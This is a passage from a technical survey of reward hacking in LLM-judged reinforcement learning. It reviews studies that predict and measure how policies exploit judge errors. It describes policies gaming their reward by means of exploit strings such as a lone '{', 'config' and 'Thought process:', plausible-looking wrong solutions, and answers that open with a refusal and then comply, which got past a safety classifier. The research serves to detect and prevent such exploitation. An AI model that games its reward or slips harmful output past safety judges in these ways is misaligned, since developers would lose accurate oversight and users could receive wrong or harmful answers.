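| Reward model alone | 60.9 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Hybrid | 64.3 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

Training with rules alone made conversation worse, and training with the reward model alone made mathematics slightly worse. Combining them improved both, even though a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly can receive almost as much reward as a correct one.

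Routing works best when the program can check everything that matters, as it nearly can for a numerical answer. A request for an explanation with a word limit doesn't fit either route. If the whole prompt goes to the program because it contains a word limit, the reply "config" still earns full marks. Splitting the prompt helps only if the judge also checks that the reply answers the request.

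## Finding a judge's weak points before and during training

Developers found most of the exploits described so far, including the one-word reply "config", by reading answers after training. Testing the judge earlier could have revealed some of the errors behind them, but developers can't tell from a list of errors which ones a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which error a policy would exploit first.

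Several language-model judges that compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

### Exposure

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get a pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start of training:

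exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern

In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. About 2.1 percent of them claimed that advanced algorithms had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted such claims 61 percent of the time. The exposure, meaning the expected number of accepted claims per step, was therefore 256 × 0.021 × 0.61, or 3.3. Another 0.6 percent of answers said that theorems would prove the result, without giving any. The judge accepted 90 percent of these, but they were so rare that their exposure was only 1.4. The policy began exploiting the algorithm claim at step 60, whereas a developer who tested only the judge would have expected it to exploit the theorem claim first.

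### Thirty-six runs with planted patterns

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such things unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of the study's 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would give an exposure below 0.03.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the policy. They took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with examples of the 14 patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the set, and they trained three versions of the policy, rotating these shares so that every pattern appeared at every level. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge.

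They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. Of the 36 runs, 24 used four judges on easy and hard problems, nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. Every ten steps, a program not used in the reward checked the policy's answers to 100 test problems. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

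The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The table compares four ways of predicting which pattern it would exploit. The last column shows the chance that a predictor ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, calculated on the 24 runs with the first four judges. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | First exploit correct, out of 12 | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
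| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Share of answers alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone ranked patterns nearly as well as exposure, probably because the judges rejected many of the patterns every time, which makes those easy to rule out. Exposure was more useful for choosing among the patterns that a judge did accept.

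A judge's ordinary accuracy is the same for every pattern in a run, so it can't identify which one the policy will exploit first. It also didn't show which judges were safer. Fine-tuning one judge raised its balanced accuracy from 93.3 to 97.9 percent, but also raised the share of problems on which it accepted "{" from 13 to 63 percent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

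Larger judges were not reliably safer either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85 percent of problems, while xVerify, a 0.5-billion-parameter model built to check answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent.

The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each with its own starting policy and two planted patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and they recorded the predictions before training. Predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. Those based on the false-positive rate alone were wrong in four runs, and those based on the share of answers alone were wrong in the other two.

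### Timing and patches

Exposure also helps to predict when exploitation begins. The first exploits in the main runs fitted the formula

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

with natural logarithms. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, from about step 138 at an exposure of 2 to about step 67 at an exposure of 4. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began about 30 percent earlier than predicted, though still within the 90 percent ranges recorded in advance.

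No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became the first exploit in the main runs, but this doesn't make 1.92 a safe limit. The formula predicts that a pattern with an exposure of 1 would be exploited at about step 280, just before these runs ended, so patterns with lower exposure might be exploited in a longer run.

Blocking a known exploit may delay the next one only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a program that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where it rejected the original first exploit, the policy found another only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure predicted the new outcome in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the run where exposure failed to predict the outcome, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 percent of the time, barely more often than it accepted the policy's answers overall (26 percent).

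### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. They had twelve pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five, it didn't exploit the judge in either run.

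GRPO's advantages help to explain this. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight, a rewarded answer has an advantage of

√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. On a hard problem, an exploit may earn the only reward in its group. Then q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If the exploit is one of six accepted answers on an easy problem, q is 6/8 and the advantage is about 0.5. In the first ten steps of the actual runs, a rewarded answer's typical advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

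The attempts that the judge rejects count too. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 63 percent of the time. That is a large improvement on hard problems, where it accepts about 21 percent of all answers, but on easy problems it accepts about 64 percent, so the pattern gains nothing. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that takes this comparison into account:

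share of answers × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q × (1 − q))

It ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for exposure.

Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, would narrow the difference in advantage between hard and easy problems, but a rewarded answer would still get about twice as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Removing hard problems would also remove their rare correct answers, which get the same large advantage as rare exploits. A developer could instead introduce hard problems later, once the policy solves more of them. Difficulty may also not be the whole explanation, since the two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources.

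The same comparison with the group average explains why one exploit can replace another. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the average reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still score above that average. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first. Exposure measured on the starting policy doesn't predict this replacement.

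### Applying the audit to dialogue

The experiment used one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and 14 known patterns, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. In dialogue, listing the patterns would be the hardest part of such an audit. For example, few developers would have thought to test for the invented usage rules that Liu and colleagues' policy learned to cite.

A developer could instead start from the policy's answers. They could score several thousand with the training judge, have people or a stronger judge check the ones it rates highly, and group its mistakes by what they have in common. Each group's share of all the scored answers already reflects both how often the policy writes that kind of answer and how often the judge overrates it. Multiplying that share by the number of answers per training step therefore gives the exposure, which is the expected number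 of such mistakes per step.

Such a sample can't rule out rare exploits. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers per starting policy and problem set. A pattern that never appears among them could still have an exposure as high as 0.19, at 95 percent confidence. At that exposure, exploitation would begin around step 1,500 if the timing formula held that far. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, so a pattern this rare could matter in a somewhat longer run.

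### Judge size, speed and depth

The planted patterns are easy to recognize on inspection. Wang studied a less obvious kind of exploitation, in which the judge has no reference answer and the policy learns to write wrong solutions that look right. Testing the judge with a list of trick phrases would not have revealed this weakness. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a neat solution that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

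Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The judge read a problem and a solution, and the reward was its adjusted probability that the final answer was correct. The study used eight judges and covered 12 policy-judge pairings in 42 runs. The table shows the seven pairings with the smaller policy, which started at 33 percent accuracy on test problems. Onset is the average step by which the judge was accepting 30 percent of the kind of wrong answers it would have rejected at the start.

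| Judge | False-positive rate before training (%) | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 (%) | Onset (step) | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45 | 99 | 14 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27 | 86 | 17 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16 | 47 | 49 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45 | 91 | 19 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28 | 76 | 23 | 30 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 43 | 99 | 13 | 2 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27 | 89 | 17 | 21 |

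Both the judge's model family and its size mattered. Three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false-positive rates of 47, 76 and 89 percent.

No pairing raised average accuracy on the test problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. To test whether the judges' errors had limited the gains, Wang repeated the training with rewards for answers that were actually correct. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges' errors had probably held it back. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can infer little about the best judge from this policy's flat accuracy with it. The policy's collapse with the weakest judges is still clear evidence of their flaws.

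Wang's results suggest that a judge's own ability affects how quickly a policy exploits it more than the judge's lead over the policy does, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects. Wang used two pairings chosen in advance to test the common explanation that the speed of exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one, so exploiting it should have taken at least as long. Instead, the policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge reached the onset threshold 2.6 times sooner.

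The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy they score, which is the situation a developer faces when training its strongest model. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did.

Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were less deeply fooled by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide, probably because the policies in the two studies exploited different kinds of errors. In Wang's study, they exploited ordinary wrong solutions, which an accuracy test covers, while Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited strings that almost never appear in such a test. A developer therefore needs both an accuracy test on ordinary answers and a search for unusual exploits.

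Wang also looked for a better early warning than the judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers. The best of eight candidates had a correlation of 0.95 with how much the policies fooled the first four judges. Wang then recorded its predictions for three new judges before training with them, and its average error was about twice that of the simpler measure. Three judges are too few to show which measure is better, but an audit measure chosen from many candidates using only a few runs can easily look more reliable than it is.

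### Validating a safety judge

The typed decision models described earlier return only probabilities, not text, and cost little enough to run that they can score every answer. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested a commercial one, Jev, as a safety reward. On harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the answer helps to cause harm. On other requests, it was 1 minus the probability that the answer is a refusal.

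The main concern was *confident misses*, which are harmful answers that Jev passes as safe with at least 93 percent confidence. A cascade that sends only uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge would never recheck them.

In a test before training, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, or 11 percent. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, missed 15 of the same 30. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed only about three. Adding Llama Guard 3 as a second scorer would therefore have caught only half of the harmful answers that Jev confidently missed.

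During training, Lee and colleagues tracked the percentage of harmful answers that the judge, Jev, confidently missed, and those misses as a percentage of all answers. For example, 100 of 1,000 answers to harmful requests might be harmful at first, with Jev confidently missing 15 of them. If only 20 of 1,000 are harmful later and Jev confidently misses 6, the first percentage doubles from 15 to 30 percent, while the second falls from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. Lee and colleagues treat training as having exploited the judge only when the second percentage rises.

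Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained with GRPO for 300 steps, and two other models were used to identify harmful answers. With Jev's probability as the reward, missed harm, as measured by the main reference model, fell in all 11 runs, and clearly in seven. In one Llama run, it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent of answers to harmful requests.

Rounding Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1 reversed the result. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. The policies' failure rate on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, fell from 28.7 to about 16.5 percent, so HarmBench would not have revealed the problem.

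Rounding discards information that could help train the policy. An answer with a 49 percent probability of harm gets the same full reward as one with a 1 percent probability. Ties were also more common with rounding. On harmful requests, all eight rewards were equal in 92 percent of groups, compared with 70 to 75 percent when the reward was the probability itself. But Lee and colleagues tried rounding on only one policy, and they don't establish which effect, if either, caused the rise.

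Changing the judge gave a less clear result. With WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward, missed harm did not change according to the main reference model, but it rose from 0.95 to 2.01 percent in one run according to the other. A developer using only the main reference model would have missed this rise. Most of the answers that caused it opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for.

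People then labelled 200 answers from the end of two of the runs that used Jev's probability. They found only 13 percent of the suspected confident misses harmful, so the reference models had greatly overestimated the missed harm. The two annotators often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.21, and never both called the same confident miss harmful. The reference models may still show whether missed harm is rising or falling, but their absolute figures aren't reliable. Stronger judges wouldn't have helped much either, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of ten confidently passed answers that people finally labelled harmful.

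The safety reward also made the policies less useful. The Llama policy won 23 and 34 percent of general chat comparisons with its original version. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless requests raised these win rates to 59 and 53 percent and lowered the failure rate on HarmBench to between 2 and 3 percent. The Qwen policy still lost more often than it won, and in one run it refused 70 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 18 percent.

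A vendor can update a commercial judge at any time, so Lee and colleagues repeated the checks on a new version of Jev. Rescoring all 4,324 test answers cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98 percent of verdicts in each set, and the new one had 29 confident misses instead of 30.

### What model developers do during training

Reports on large models describe several ways of limiting exploitation while training is under way, though they rarely measure how well these work.

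*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's report on a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, gives the clearest account of an attempt that fell short. For open-ended tasks, a judge compared each answer with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. MiniMax tuned this judge on a human-labelled benchmark with several blind judgments per example, and kept training data on which the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. To reduce the judge's preference for length, the company also varied the length and quality of the training answers, added adversarial examples and changed the judge's architecture.

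These fixes often failed to prevent the length bias during reinforcement learning. MiniMax therefore monitored answer length throughout the run and recalibrated the judge immediately when answers grew longer and earned more reward without doing the task better. It also clipped and normalized the rewards so that superficial features could not produce extreme scores.

MiniMax saw the earlier fixes fail in real training, although it publishes no figures on this. Whether the remedy worked is less certain, because the report doesn't give the threshold for recalibrating the judge, how often the judge was recalibrated, or how answer lengths compared before and after.

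Recalibrating a judge during a run also makes its scores harder to interpret, because a jump in average reward may come from the new judge rather than from better answers. A developer could score the same saved answers with both versions, as Lee and colleagues did after the vendor's update. The saved set should include recent answers, since older ones may not contain the habit that prompted the change.

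According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last stage of reinforcement learning. Programs scored the mathematics, coding and logic tasks, and reward models scored general requests.

DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order chosen at random to reduce position bias. To reduce length bias, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. DeepSeek still observed reward hacking, and a plot in the report shows the reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls.

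That plot has more than one possible explanation, since a policy trained on everyday requests might lose some programming skill even with a perfect scorer. The report also doesn't compare 400 steps with other limits, so 400 is one developer's choice rather than a general rule.

A short phase might help because it limits how often the policy is rewarded for a pattern the judge wrongly favors. At the 512 answers per step used in DeepSeek's earlier stage, a pattern found in one of every 10,000 answers would earn at most about 20 rewards in 400 steps and 87 in 1,700, if it became no more common. Lyu and colleagues' policies had collected 234 to 804 rewards for a pattern before exploitation set in. Those figures come from a much smaller policy on a different task, but they show why limiting the number of answers scored may work better than limiting the number of steps.

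In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI keeps training the judge while the policy trains, using the policy's latest answers to tasks that a program can check. The model acts as its own judge and ranks its answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs. It applies general rubrics, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of request.

Updating the judge should help it keep up with the policy on mathematics and code. The report says the improvement carries over to subjective tasks, but doesn't compare results on those tasks with and without the updates. A judge could get better at spotting arithmetic errors and still overrate wordy expressions of sympathy. Comparing its scores with human labels on recent conversations would measure this directly.

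Kimi K2's training also checks separately for replies that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. It sets a length limit for each type of task and penalizes replies that exceed it. Unlike MiniMax's monitoring, a fixed limit doesn't require anyone to make a decision during the run.

A language model can also do some of the monitoring. *AMARIS* (2026) prompts a model to examine training answers, trace an unwanted behavior to a flaw in the rubric and suggest a correction, such as deducting one point for replies longer than three paragraphs when the user didn't ask for that length. The prompt allows changes to one set of criteria and keeps another fixed.

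### Choosing what to monitor

Even a true measure of quality can mislead a developer who takes it from the training answers. In Wang's runs with the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of correct training answers rose from 23 to 47 percent, but accuracy on test problems barely changed when the policy always chose its most probable next token. Further checks showed that most of the early rise came from the policy sampling its usual answers more consistently. The same thing happened early in training when the reward was for correct answers, so it isn't a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge, but a developer could easily mistake it for new skill.

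Held-out prompts and constant sampling settings give a better comparison. On held-out prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57 percent of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91 percent after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 percent. In dialogue, human labels would have to replace the measure of correctness.
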